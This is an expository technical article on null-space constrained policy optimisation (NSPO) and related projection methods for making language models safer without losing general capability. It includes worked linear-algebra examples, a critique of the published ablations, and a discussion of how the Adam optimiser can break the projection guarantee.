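# Null-space constrained policy optimisation for safe reinforcement learning

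## Background: policies, safety constraints and null spaces

Null-space constrained policy optimisation is a family of reinforcement learning methods that improve a system at one thing while confining each change to directions that leave some other, protected behaviour unchanged. The best-known is NSPO (Null-Space constrained Policy Optimization). Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, use it to make a language model safer without reducing its skill at mathematics, coding and following instructions. Related methods keep a robot inside its physical limits, or keep a safe language model safe during training for a new task.

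In most safe reinforcement learning, the reward defines the task and the constraint enforces safety. NSPO instead trains for safety and uses the constraint to protect general capability, though many readers will expect the reverse from the name.

### Policies and policy gradients

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and reward. In each situation (the state), the system takes an action, receives a number (the reward) and moves to a new state. A policy is the rule that maps a state to a probability distribution over actions. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) uses the usual measure of a policy π, its expected total discounted reward J(π). A reward that arrives t steps later is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor below 1. Training searches for a policy with a high J.

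The policy is normally a neural network with many parameters θ. There are too many settings of θ to try them all, so the search is local. The policy gradient g contains the slope of the expected reward J with respect to each parameter. A small step from θ to θ′ changes J by about g·(θ′ − θ), so among small steps of the same length, a step along g increases J the most.

Training has to estimate g from the system's behaviour. For each action the system took, training computes the direction in θ that would make the action more probable and weights that direction by the action's advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average from that state. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely, and actions with a negative advantage become less likely.

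A language model fits this scheme fairly naturally. The state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Since the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, we can also treat the response as a single action and the policy as a map from a prompt to a distribution over responses. The model usually receives one reward, at the end of the response, after a checker compares the final answer with the correct one or a classifier rates the text as harmful or harmless.

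### One step of GRPO

NSPO modifies Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older standard, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward, which is the baseline for judging whether an action is good or bad. This network takes a lot of memory and is hard to train when only the last token receives a reward. GRPO drops it and compares each response with the policy's other responses to the same prompt.

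GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt from the policy as it stands at the start of the step. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question, but this example uses four responses to one harmful prompt. A classifier gives a harmless response a reward of 1 and a harmful one 0. If only one response is harmless, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so the harmless response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each harmful one gets −0.58. In the basic version of GRPO, every token in a response gets that response's advantage.

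Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 produce exactly the same four advantages as rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, although the responses hardly differ in quality. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this as a bias of GRPO, since prompts whose responses vary little in correctness get extra weight. When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. (The variant in *AgentMath* (2025) adds a small constant to the denominator so that the division stays defined.) In safety training, a prompt therefore stops contributing once the model answers it harmlessly every time.

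The update itself works on probabilities. For each token, let r be its probability under the policy that training is now adjusting, divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. GRPO maximises, averaged over tokens and responses,

min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ) − β·KL

where A is the advantage and "clip" cuts r off at the two bounds. Set ε to 0.2. A token of the harmless response earns more as its probability rises, until r reaches 1.2; beyond that the first term is flat and the token stops pushing. A token of a harmful response stops pushing once its probability has fallen by a fifth. Should an update go the wrong way and make that harmful token 50% more likely, the minimum selects the unclipped value and the correction stays in force. The reason for all this caution is that four samples from the old policy are poor evidence about a policy that has moved far away from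 it. In *DeepSeekMath*'s own run the policy made one update per batch of samples, so r equalled 1 when the gradient was taken and the clip had nothing to do. It starts to matter when a trainer reuses the same samples for several updates.

The last term is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. If a token has probability p under the policy and q under the reference, *DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence as q/p − ln(q/p) − 1. This is zero when p and q are equal and positive otherwise; for p = 0.5 and q = 0.25 it is 0.19. The coefficient β weights the penalty, and *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. PPO for language models usually subtracts the penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO adds it directly to the loss, so it does not enter the advantage calculation.

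The penalty is a rather blunt way to protect old skills because it resists departures from the reference model in general, including those the training is meant to produce. Recent work does not always use it. *AgentMath* leaves it out to encourage exploration, following DAPO, an earlier GRPO variant. NSPO also drops it and relies on a projection instead.

### Safety constraints and the alignment tax

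A designer who can specify only a reward has to express a safety rule as a penalty in that reward. Achiam and colleagues give the example of an industrial robot arm that learns to assemble a product and might damage itself or injure someone nearby while it experiments. Stating a safety limit directly is often easier than choosing the right penalty for an injury. The standard formalism for this is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which they credit to Altman (1999). A CMDP adds to the reward one or more cost functions, each with a limit on its expected cumulative value. A policy is feasible if it satisfies every limit, and the problem is to find the feasible policy with the highest expected reward. Lagrangian methods adjust a penalty on the cost until the limit is met, while trust-region methods take steps small enough for their estimates of reward and cost to stay reliable.

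Because the constraint limits only expected cost, a policy can satisfy it and still take isolated unsafe actions, as *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Suppose the budget is 1 per episode. A policy that incurs no cost in 99 of every 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other is feasible. That may be tolerable if the cost represents gearbox wear, but not if it represents collisions with people. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024) set a stricter requirement for robots, that the limit hold in every state the robot visits, both during and after training. They object that CMDP methods often violate their constraints before they reach a safe final policy.

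Niu and colleagues also write the safety training of a language model as a constrained problem, but they constrain capability, whereas a roboticist would constrain safety. They minimise a safety loss while keeping general performance no more than a small tolerance below that of the original model. The loss of general capability caused by safety training is called the alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the score on a general test suite before safety training minus the score after it. A model that drops from 75% to 72% has a tax of three percentage points, and one that improves has a negative tax.

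Researchers disagree about how large the tax is, and the measurements don't settle it. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), the paper on the dialogue agent Sparrow, reported a negligible tax on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, compared with the same underlying model steered only by a prompt. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) compared a 3-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and found that it lost capability on common-sense questions, reading comprehension and translation. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later experiment in which a reasoning model was trained for safety on two different datasets, and better safety came with a greater loss of capability. The survey calls this loss the "safety tax" and includes the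 word "inevitably" in its definition.

The Sparrow result is hard to reconcile with "inevitably". *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, notes that the trade-off appears under particular training and evaluation protocols, and recommends measuring safety and utility together instead of assuming a loss. This seems the better reading. The tax is specific to a model, a training run and a set of tests, so anyone who claims to have reduced it has to show first that it existed.

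Null-space methods address one source of the tax, interference, in which a safety update alters parameters along directions that the model's other skills depend on. Sun and colleagues also name the choice of data, a badly specified objective, miscalibrated refusals, optimiser settings and the sensitivity of benchmarks as sources. If a model learns from its training data to refuse harmless questions about household chemicals, a projection doesn't fix the problem.

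### Null spaces and orthogonal projections

Much of a language model consists of linear layers. A linear layer multiplies an input vector k by a matrix of weights W to produce the output Wk. In a real model, k describes one token and has thousands of entries, but two entries are enough to show the idea.

Suppose the layer's weight matrix W is the single row (3, 4), and the protected data is one token whose input to the layer is the column vector K = (2, 1). The output for this token is 3×2 + 4×1 = 10. Adding the row (1, −2) to W changes that output by 1×2 − 2×1 = 0. The new weights are (4, 2), and the output is still 4×2 + 2×1 = 10.

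The direction (1, −2) lies in the null space of K, the set of directions that K sends to zero. Every multiple of it lies there too, so an update a hundred times as long would also leave the output at 10. For matrices of any size the argument is one line of algebra. If an update Δ satisfies ΔK = 0, then (W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK = WK, and the layer treats the protected inputs exactly as before. Niu and colleagues build NSPO on this identity. (Strictly this is the *left* null space, because the update stands to the left of K; they shorten the name, as do most people in this field.)

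The layer's output still changes for every input that isn't a multiple of (2, 1). For example, a token with input (1, 0) used to produce 3 and now produces 4. The new training can have an effect in this layer only through such inputs.

A gradient will rarely fall inside the null space by luck, so the method has to put it there. Suppose training proposes to change the weights by (3, 1). That step is the sum of two perpendicular parts, (2.8, 1.4), which is a multiple of the protected input, and (0.2, −0.4), which is a multiple of (1, −2). An orthogonal projection keeps the part inside the chosen subspace and deletes the rest. Here the projection matrix is

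P = (1/5) × [ 1  −2 ; −2  4 ]

with the semicolon separating the rows, and (3, 1)P = (0.2, −0.4). Applied to the protected token, the projected step contributes 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. P is symmetric, and PP = P, since a second projection finds nothing left to delete.

This protection shortens the training step. In the same example, the proposed step had a length of 3.16 and the projected step has a length of 0.45, a reduction of 86%. A proposed step of (1, −1) would have kept 95% of its length. How much training loses depends on how much its gradients overlap with the protected directions, which cannot be determined from the algebra in advance.

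Protecting more data also leaves less freedom to update the layer. If a second protected token has input (1, 1), an update (a, b) must satisfy both 2a + b = 0 and a + b = 0. Only (0, 0) does, so the layer cannot change. Real layers have far more than two dimensions, but a sample of general text also contains far more tokens than a layer has dimensions, so the exact null space can vanish in the same way. Practical methods avoid this by setting a threshold for how much the protected data uses a direction, and treating directions below it as free.

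### What to protect, and where to impose the condition

Before applying this algebra, a practitioner has to decide which existing behaviour is worth keeping and at risk from further training. A developer fixing a safety problem in a capable model will want to protect its capabilities. A company that lets customers fine-tune (train further) a safe model will want to protect its refusals, which such training can weaken even when the customers' data are harmless. Someone with a robot arm will want to keep it within a physical limit.

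The practitioner must also choose what the condition applies to. NSPO applies it to a layer's activations, meaning the inputs the layer receives on protected data, as in the example above. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does the same with activations from harmful prompts. Its method, GuardSpace, is meant to keep the model's refusals intact during later training.

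Another approach is to compute the gradient of a loss on the protected data, called a reference gradient, and require that its inner product with the update be zero. If the reference gradient is (2, 1), a small step along (1, −2) leaves the protected loss approximately unchanged. The approximation is linear, and the loss may curve. Sun and colleagues use this condition in their method, OGPSA, to protect capability. Zhang, Ma and colleagues use it to protect safety in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026). Their method, SPF, removes from the gradients of a new task whatever conflicts with a few dominant safety directions.

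For a robot, the null-space condition applies to the motion of the state, so the policy network's weights can change in any direction. Suppose a joint at position s must keep 2s at or below 10. ATACOM, a method by Liu and colleagues, adds a slack variable μ for the unused room, so that 2s + μ = 10. The constraint's Jacobian, its matrix of partial derivatives, is then the row (2, 1). The product of this row and the velocity (1, −2) is zero, since the slack shrinks by two units when the joint advances by one. The joint is within its limit as long as the slack isn't negative. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) describes the permitted directions as the null space of the Jacobian.

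| What is protected | What training improves | Where the condition applies | Condition | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | Safety | A layer's activations on general tasks | (update)K = 0 | NSPO, Niu and colleagues |
| General capability | Safety | Loss gradients on general data | Inner product of update and reference gradients = 0 | OGPSA, Sun and colleagues |
| Learned safety behaviour | A new task | A layer's activations on harmful prompts | (update)K = 0 | GuardSpace, Zhang and colleagues |
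| Learned safety behaviour | A new task | Loss gradients on safety data | Inner product of update and main safety directions = 0, where the two conflict | SPF, Zhang and colleagues |
| A physical limit | A robot's task reward | Motion of the state | Constraint Jacobian × velocity = 0 | ATACOM, Liu and colleagues |

Only NSPO and ATACOM are strictly reinforcement learning methods. Sun and colleagues apply OGPSA to supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example responses, and to direct preference optimisation, where it learns from pairs of better and worse ones. GuardSpace and SPF are methods for supervised fine-tuning. The table includes these methods because the projection serves the same purpose whatever loss the gradient comes from.

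The language-model methods also apply at different stages of training. NSPO constrains only the safety training, so it does not prevent later fine-tuning from eroding the safety gained. GuardSpace and SPF start from a model that is already safe, so any loss of general capability from making it safe has already occurred.

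## Building the projection from a model's activations

Before safety training starts, NSPO builds a projection matrix for each layer it constrains, using the original model and a sample of ordinary prompts. This step uses no safety data, so a developer can compute the matrices once and reuse them for several safety runs on the same model.

### From prompts to a projection matrix

Niu and colleagues randomly sample 1,000 examples from a mixture of general instructions (which they label "common sense"), grade-school mathematics problems and programming problems. They run these through the base model (the model before safety training) without changing its weights.

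At each linear layer, the researchers record the input vector for every token. These vectors are the columns of the activation matrix K, which has d rows and N columns, where d is the vector length and N is the number of tokens. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, one of the two models they train, most layers take vectors of length 4,096. If the 1,000 examples average 200 tokens (a round figure for illustration), N is 200,000 and K has about 800 million entries at each of these layers, or 3.3 gigabytes at four bytes per entry.

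The next step replaces K with KKᵀ, the product of K and its transpose. This d by d matrix takes up only 67 megabytes in this example, and its size doesn't depend on the number of tokens. It equals the sum of kkᵀ over all tokens, where k is one token's vector, so a program can add up these terms one token at a time without storing K.

NSPO then decomposes this matrix as KKᵀ = UΛUᵀ. The columns of U are d perpendicular vectors of length 1, the eigenvectors, and the diagonal matrix Λ holds one eigenvalue for each. (The paper calls this a singular value decomposition, which for a matrix of this type comes to the same thing.) The eigenvalue λ of an eigenvector u has a concrete meaning here:

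λ = uᵀKKᵀu = (u·k₁)² + (u·k₂)² + … + (u·k_N)²

The eigenvalue for a unit eigenvector u is the squared component of each token's activation along u, summed over the sample. A large eigenvalue means that the protected data has large activation components along u, and a zero eigenvalue means that no token's activation has any component along u.

Finally, NSPO discards every eigenvector whose eigenvalue is above 5×10⁻⁴. The remaining eigenvectors become the columns of a matrix Û, and the projection matrix is P = ÛÛᵀ. Multiplying a gradient by P removes its component along the discarded, heavily used directions.

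### Why KKᵀ can stand in for K

The shortcut is legitimate only if K and KKᵀ have the same left null space. The proof takes a few lines.

K and KKᵀ have the same left null space. If xᵀK = 0, then xᵀKKᵀ = (xᵀK)Kᵀ = 0. Conversely, if xᵀKKᵀ = 0, then multiplying on the right by x gives xᵀKKᵀx = 0. The left side is the squared length of Kᵀx, so Kᵀx = 0, and transposing gives xᵀK = 0.

An update matrix Δ satisfies ΔK = 0 exactly when every row r of Δ satisfies rK = 0, so the result for vectors also applies to update matrices. The argument holds for any number of tokens, however the model produced them.

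### The earlier use in AlphaEdit

Niu and colleagues take this technique from *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which used it to change individual facts in a language model without retraining the model. *AlphaEdit* in turn credits the projection to Adam-NSCL, a 2021 method for training a network on several tasks one after another without losing performance on the earlier ones.

Fact editing treats certain layers as lookup tables. The vector that enters such a layer, called the key, encodes a subject and a relation, such as "the latest Olympic Game was held in". The vector that leaves it, called the value, encodes the answer, "Paris". To change the answer, an editor solves for a weight change that maps the same key to a new value. That weight change may also change the answers to other questions.

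MEMIT, an earlier editing method, handles this with a compromise: it puts the keys of the facts to be preserved into the same least-squares problem as the new facts, which penalises changes along a direction more heavily the larger its eigenvalue. AlphaEdit uses a hard threshold instead. It takes keys from 100,000 randomly chosen Wikipedia facts, blocks changes along every direction whose eigenvalue exceeds 0.01, and leaves changes along the rest unrestricted.

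Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B and then tested it on related subjects that the edits should have left alone. The model preferred the correct fact on 89.5% of these prompts before editing, 51.6% after editing with MEMIT, and 67.9% after editing with AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit's projection therefore prevented much of the loss, but the score still fell by 21.6 points. It fell despite a proof that the preserved knowledge doesn't change, because the proof covers only the sampled keys and the test prompts had different ones.

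Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the experiment and got 69.0%. They stress that the null space comes from one fixed sample, so the guarantee is local to that snapshot. When they continued up to 10,000 facts, performance was stable to 3,000 edits and degraded after about 5,000. NSPO also computes its matrices once from one sample, but the edit counts don't transfer because NSPO takes gradient steps towards a single goal instead of solving thousands of separate edits.

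### Why the null space is only approximate

The running example has about fifty times as many tokens as dimensions, so every eigenvalue of KKᵀ is positive unless the layer's inputs satisfy an exact linear relation. The free space then exists only because the threshold treats small eigenvalues as zero, and changes along these directions can slightly alter the protected outputs.

Three dimensions are enough to see how this works. Let the protected tokens be (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). Then

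KKᵀ = [ 2  1  0 ; 1  1  0 ; 0  0  0 ]

with eigenvalues of about 2.62, 0.38 and 0. The two tokens fill the plane of the first two axes and leave the third axis free. P keeps the third entry of an update and deletes the other two, so a proposed update of (3, 1, 2) becomes (0, 0, 2), and neither token's output changes.

Adding a token (0, 0, 0.02) raises the third axis's eigenvalue from zero to 0.02² = 4×10⁻⁴. This is below the threshold of 5×10⁻⁴, so P is unchanged and still allows updates along that axis. The threshold therefore permits the update (0, 0, 2), even though it changes the new token's output by 0.04.

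With ten such tokens the eigenvalue is 4×10⁻³, well above the threshold, so the projection now excludes the third axis. Two tokens would have been enough. P is now the zero matrix, and this layer can learn nothing from safety training. The eigenvalue rose because more tokens in the sample have a component along the third axis, although no token's component is larger than before.

### Whether to divide by the number of tokens

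The last step of that example depends on KKᵀ being a sum. Many programs divide this matrix by N to get an average, which changes the meaning of a given threshold.

With ten small tokens and the two original ones, the average for the third axis is 4×10⁻³ / 12, or 3.3×10⁻⁴, and the axis stays open. Adding more of these tokens cannot close it, because the average never exceeds 4×10⁻⁴. But averaging can also dilute a skill that few prompts exercise until NSPO treats it as unused. If small tokens are added until the sample contains 764 tokens in total, the eigenvalue of 0.38 also shrinks to just under 5×10⁻⁴. NSPO would then open that direction too, although the token (1, 0, 0) has a component of 0.53 along it.

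With a sum, extra data cannot lower the eigenvalues, so the free space never gains dimensions as the sample grows. With an average, the free space tends to settle at a size that reflects the mix of data. Niu and colleagues write KKᵀ with no division and attribute their sample-size results to larger samples leaving a smaller null space, which is consistent with a sum.

A plain sum can cause rounding problems, though. If the entries of the layer's inputs are around 1 in size, the average eigenvalue of KKᵀ is about N, or 200,000 in the running example, which is 400 million times the threshold. Single precision carries only about seven significant digits, so the rounding error would be larger than eigenvalues near the threshold. With inputs of this size, a cut-off of 5×10⁻⁴ is meaningful only if the implementation uses double precision or divides by N. Anyone reusing the cut-off needs to know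 which convention the code follows, because dividing by N shrinks the eigenvalues by a factor of 200,000 for this sample.

### What the ablations found

An ablation changes one part of a method and keeps the rest fixed. Niu and colleagues ran three on the projection matrix, varying the source of the general data, the number of samples and the threshold. They draw a conclusion from each:

- A mixture of domains preserves general capability better than any single domain.
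- A larger sample preserves capability better but makes the model less safe.
- A smaller threshold preserves capability better at the cost of safety, and a moderate one gives the best balance.

The detailed scores are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The attack success rate (ASR) measures safety as the share of harmful prompts that draw a response judged harmful, so lower is better. SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests in 44 risk categories, has its own column below because its rates are far higher than those of the other safety tests. The last two columns are plain averages of the published scores.

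| Setting | SORRY-Bench ASR (%) | Mean ASR, six safety tests (%) | Mean score, seven capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 41.88 | 9.3 | 58.87 |
| Source: code | 21.82 | 4.4 | 59.17 |
| Source: general instructions | 26.14 | 5.4 | 59.33 |
| Source: mathematics | 23.41 | 4.9 | 59.33 |
| Source: mixture | 23.86 | 4.5 | 59.34 |
| 512 samples | 20.91 | 4.1 | 58.77 |
| 1,024 samples | 23.86 | 4.9 | 59.34 |
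| 1,536 samples | 23.64 | 4.8 | 59.41 |
| 2,048 samples | 22.73 | 4.5 | 59.22 |
| Threshold 0.05 | 21.14 | 4.2 | 59.13 |
| Threshold 0.005 | 21.82 | 4.4 | 59.12 |
| Threshold 0.0005 | 22.95 | 4.7 | 59.32 |

The mixture has the highest capability average of the four sources, by one hundredth of a point. The matrix built from mathematics led to the lowest score of the four on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics (82.94%, against 83.40% for general instructions), and to the highest on the coding test. This suggests that the choice of data matters little, since otherwise the mathematics matrix should protect mathematics best. The one sizeable gap is on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, where the code-only matrix scored 92.36% and the mixture 94.41%.

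Capability rises as the sample size grows from 512 to 1,536, then dips. About half of the gain between 512 and 1,024 comes from one test of olympiad problems, where the score rose from 36.4% to 38.5%. The safety average gets worse from 512 to 1,024 and then recovers, so it fits the stated trend only at the first step.

ALERT, a set of adversarial prompts, supports the trend better. The ASR on it rises at every step, from 0.56% with 512 samples to 1.21% with 2,048, or from about 14 harmful responses to 30 on roughly 2,500 prompts. But the threshold results conflict with the proposed explanation, that a smaller free space hampers safety training. Lowering the threshold shrinks the free space, as adding samples does, so it should also have raised ALERT's ASR, which instead fell from 1.17% to 0.67%.

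On SORRY-Bench, the harmful response rate does change in the stated direction, from 21.14% at a threshold of 0.05 to 22.95% at 0.0005, or from 93 to 101 harmful responses out of 440 prompts. The sampling error on each rate is about two percentage points, and somewhat less for a comparison on identical prompts, so a difference of eight responses is weak evidence for a trend across a hundredfold change in threshold. The evidence for a moderate threshold is weaker still. The middle value, 0.005, is best on neither average, and Niu and colleagues use the smallest of the three values in their main experiments.

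The main experiments, the row for 1,024 samples and the row for a threshold of 0.0005 should all describe nearly the same configuration, assuming the other settings stayed at their defaults, so comparing them gives another way to judge the noise. Their SORRY-Bench rates are 19.54%, 23.86% and 22.95%. This 4.32-point spread is as large as the spread across the four data sources and larger than the spread across sample sizes or thresholds. A change of test doesn't seem to explain it, because the model before safety training scores 41.88% in both the main results and the ablations.

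The testing itself also adds some noise. The rows for the mixture and for 1,024 samples have identical scores on all seven capability tests, which suggests they describe the same trained model. Yet on JailbreakBench, which has 100 prompts, one has an ASR of 2% and the other 4%.

The results seem to depend little on these settings within the ranges tried. Every row roughly halves the ASR on SORRY-Bench, and only the one with 512 samples falls below the original model's capability average. A rough choice will therefore probably do for someone who wants to use NSPO. But this insensitivity is weaker support for the theory behind the method, because the scores would look much the same if the contents of K made little difference. The tables also omit the number of directions that each setting left free. If very few eigenvalues lie between 0.0005 and 0.05, for instance, the three thresholds would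 produce almost the same P.

### Choosing a sample and a threshold

The main reason to use a larger sample is to cover more kinds of input. The projection protects the model's behaviour on inputs like those in the sample, so if the sample contains no Finnish, the model keeps its skill in Finnish only to the extent that this skill shares directions with the sampled text. A sample of questions alone also omits the vectors that arise while the model writes its answers. A larger sample adds only modest computation, because the model processes each added example once and the decomposition takes the same amount of computation regardless of sample size.

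A larger sample has the drawback of leaving less room for safety training. With a plain sum, even redundant data has this effect. Including every example twice doubles each eigenvalue, which has the same effect on P as halving the threshold, but adds no coverage. A developer who enlarges the sample should therefore add different kinds of text. With a plain sum, it also makes sense to raise the threshold in proportion to the number of tokens, so that volume alone doesn't reduce the number of directions available for safety training.

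A higher threshold lets safety training update the model along more directions, but it also allows more change on the protected data. The amount of change depends on how far the update moves along the added directions, which the eigenvalues alone don't determine. A higher threshold is worth trying if the safety reward stops rising while the model still answers many harmful prompts. If general scores fall during training, a lower threshold is one remedy. If scores fall in only one subject, adding examples from that subject to the protected data is a more direct fix, because it blocks the directions that the subject uses and leaves most of the others available.

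There is no particular reason for a threshold of 5×10⁻⁴ to suit another model. If a layer's inputs are ten times larger, its eigenvalues are a hundred times larger, and the same threshold leaves far fewer directions free. Layers within one model can differ in this way too. A relative rule would transfer better, such as freeing the least-used directions until together they account for a fixed, tiny share of the layer's total squared activation. Whichever rule developers choose, they can easily record the number of free directions in each layer, which would show immediately whether a change of sample or threshold had altered the projection at all.

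## Applying the projection in a policy-gradient step

Once the projection matrices exist, NSPO's safety training is the same as ordinary GRPO, except that it multiplies each gradient by a projection matrix before updating the weights and leaves out the KL penalty.

### One training step

Niu and colleagues train on about 11,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset with human safety labels. A training step goes as follows:

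1. The current policy writes a group of responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. Llama-Guard-4-12B, a 12-billion-parameter safety classifier, scores every response, and GRPO converts the scores into advantages.
3. Backpropagation computes the gradient G of the GRPO objective for each weight matrix W.
4. The trainer multiplies G on the right by that layer's projection matrix P.
5. The optimiser updates W using GP.

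The classifier rewards only harmlessness, so a flat refusal earns as much as a careful and useful answer.

In symbols, the NSPO gradient is the average over responses and tokens of

A · r · ∇log π(token) · P

where A is the advantage, r is GRPO's probability ratio and the gradient is taken with respect to W. A plain gradient step with learning rate η then gives

(W + ηGP)K = WK + ηG(PK) = WK

because PK = 0 when the null space is exact. (Niu and colleagues write a minus sign, as for a loss, although GRPO maximises its objective. The protection works the same way for either sign.)

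We multiply G by P on the right because the columns of W correspond to the layer's inputs. Each row of G is a proposed change to the weights that one output applies to those inputs, and right multiplication projects every row. Multiplying on the left would instead restrict which outputs could change.

The projection acts only on the weight gradients, so developers can delete the projection matrices after training, and the finished model runs as fast as the original. P stays fixed throughout training, though some related methods recompute their subspace as the model changes.

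This rule covers weight matrices, but a language model has other parameters. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has bias vectors in its attention layers, and changing a bias shifts the layer's output on every input, whatever P is. To preserve the protection, an implementation should freeze such parameters or constrain them separately.

### Why NSPO drops the KL penalty

Niu and colleagues argue that the KL penalty works against the safety objective. The reference model is the model before safety training, which still answers some harmful prompts. If it gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0.5, and training has lowered this to 0.25, raising the probability back towards 0.5 would reduce the penalty. The penalty has no effect at the first step, when the two models are identical, but it opposes the safety objective more strongly as training succeeds.

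The training data adds to the conflict. GRPO measures the divergence on the responses it samples, which in safety training are all responses to safety prompts. The penalty therefore discourages change in the behaviour that the training is supposed to change. It protects skills such as mathematics and coding only indirectly, because the divergence is never measured on them. NSPO computes its projection from general data, so its protection at least targets the general skills it is meant to preserve.

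In the ablation, GRPO with the penalty kept more general capability than GRPO without it, but lost much of the safety gain. The penalty's strength is unclear because β is 0.1 in the text but 0.001 in the table of settings.

Niu and colleagues also claim that the projection replaces the penalty's other function, preventing over-optimisation of the reward. This seems only half right. Long training against a safety classifier can produce responses that it wrongly rates as harmless. The KL penalty limits how far the policy can move towards such responses. The projection limits changes on general inputs, but it lets the policy move any distance along the free directions. A model trained with NSPO could therefore keep its mathematical ability while its answers to harmful prompts degenerate into text that only the classifier would accept. Anyone who drops the penalty should read samples of those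 answers as well as monitor the reward.

### What a safety prompt can still teach a layer

The projection also determines how much a layer can learn from each safety prompt. Let the layer's input be x and its output y = Wx. Backpropagation first computes an output error δ, which describes how the objective changes as each entry of y changes. The gradient for the weights is then the product δxᵀ. Since P is symmetric, projecting it gives

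δxᵀP = δ(Px)ᵀ

The projection leaves the output error unchanged, but the layer learns as if its input were Px, so the part of x in the protected directions does not affect the update.

In the three-dimensional layer from the previous section, the protected tokens span the first two axes and the third is free. A safety prompt with input x = (1, 1, 0.5) therefore has Px = (0, 0, 0.5). An unprojected step changes the output on this prompt by ηδ‖x‖² = 2.25ηδ. At the same learning rate, a projected step changes it by ηδ‖Px‖² = 0.25ηδ, which is one ninth as much.

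A safety prompt with input (1, 1, 0) contributes nothing to this layer's update, because its projected input is zero. The model may still learn from the prompt in other layers, which have different inputs and projections.

The projection can also make it harder for a layer to tell prompts apart. Suppose a harmless prompt, unlike anything in the protected sample, has input (−1, 1, 0.5). Without the projection, training on the harmful prompt (1, 1, 0.5) would change the output on the harmless one by 0.25ηδ, a ninth of the change on the harmful prompt itself. With the projection, both outputs change by 0.25ηδ, because the projection removes the first two entries and the prompts differ only there. If that change pushes towards refusal, this layer pushes both prompts towards it equally. Other layers may separate them, but the example shows why the protected sample should include harmless questions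 that resemble harmful ones.

Raising the learning rate ninefold would restore the original change on (1, 1, 0.5), but it would cause too large a change on prompts with a larger free component, so no single rate suits every prompt. The higher rate would also multiply any leakage through directions that are only approximately free. Niu and colleagues use the same rate, 10⁻⁶, for NSPO and for the GRPO runs they compare it with.

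### How the optimiser can undo the projection

The identity (W + ηGP)K = WK assumes that the weights move by a fixed multiple of the projected gradient. Developers rarely train language models that way. They usually use AdamW, which combines the Adam optimiser with weight decay, and both can break the identity.

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of the squared gradient. It moves the weight by the first average divided by the square root of the second, times the learning rate. At the first step this ratio is the sign of the gradient, so every weight with a non-zero gradient moves by about the same amount.

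In the earlier example of a layer with one protected token, K = (2, 1), a step along the projected gradient (1, −2) doesn't change the protected output. But Adam's first step turns this gradient into about (1, −1), which changes the protected output by 2 − 1 = 1 times the learning rate. The same step changes the output for an unprotected token with input (1, 0) by just as much. Lowering the learning rate doesn't help, because it reduces the damage and the useful learning in the same proportion.

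The division causes the problem. The running average of the gradients is harmless because a weighted sum of null-space vectors is still in the null space. Gradient descent with momentum uses only that average, so it keeps the protection as long as P stays fixed.

*UP-MOPD* (2026) proves a similar result for training one model on several domains at once, where no step should make any domain worse. Projecting the gradient is equivalent to projecting the update under plain gradient descent, but an optimiser that scales each coordinate separately can produce a step that violates a constraint the gradient satisfied. In the paper's example, the domain gradients are (2, −1) and (0, 3), and their average is (1, 1). A small step against the average lowers both losses. If the optimiser triples the second coordinate, the step becomes (−1, −3), and the first loss rises because 2×(−1) + (−1)×(−3) = 1.

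The size of the leak depends on how unevenly Adam scales the weights, and would be zero if Adam scaled them all equally. *Model Compression with Exact Budget Constraints via Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) bounds the leak by the product of the averaged gradient's length, the protected direction's length, and the largest deviation of Adam's scaling factors from a common value. In the example above, Adam multiplies the two coordinates by 1 and 0.5, which each deviate from their mean by 0.25. Both vectors have length √5, so the bound is 1.25, and the actual leak is 1.

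Rounding can add to the leak. Suppose the exact projected gradient for some weight is zero, but rounding leaves 10⁻⁶. Adam adds a small constant to its denominator, typically 10⁻⁸, so its first step for this weight is still 99% of the learning rate. Later steps will partly cancel if the rounding error keeps changing sign, but a tiny residual in the gradient doesn't guarantee a tiny change in the weights.

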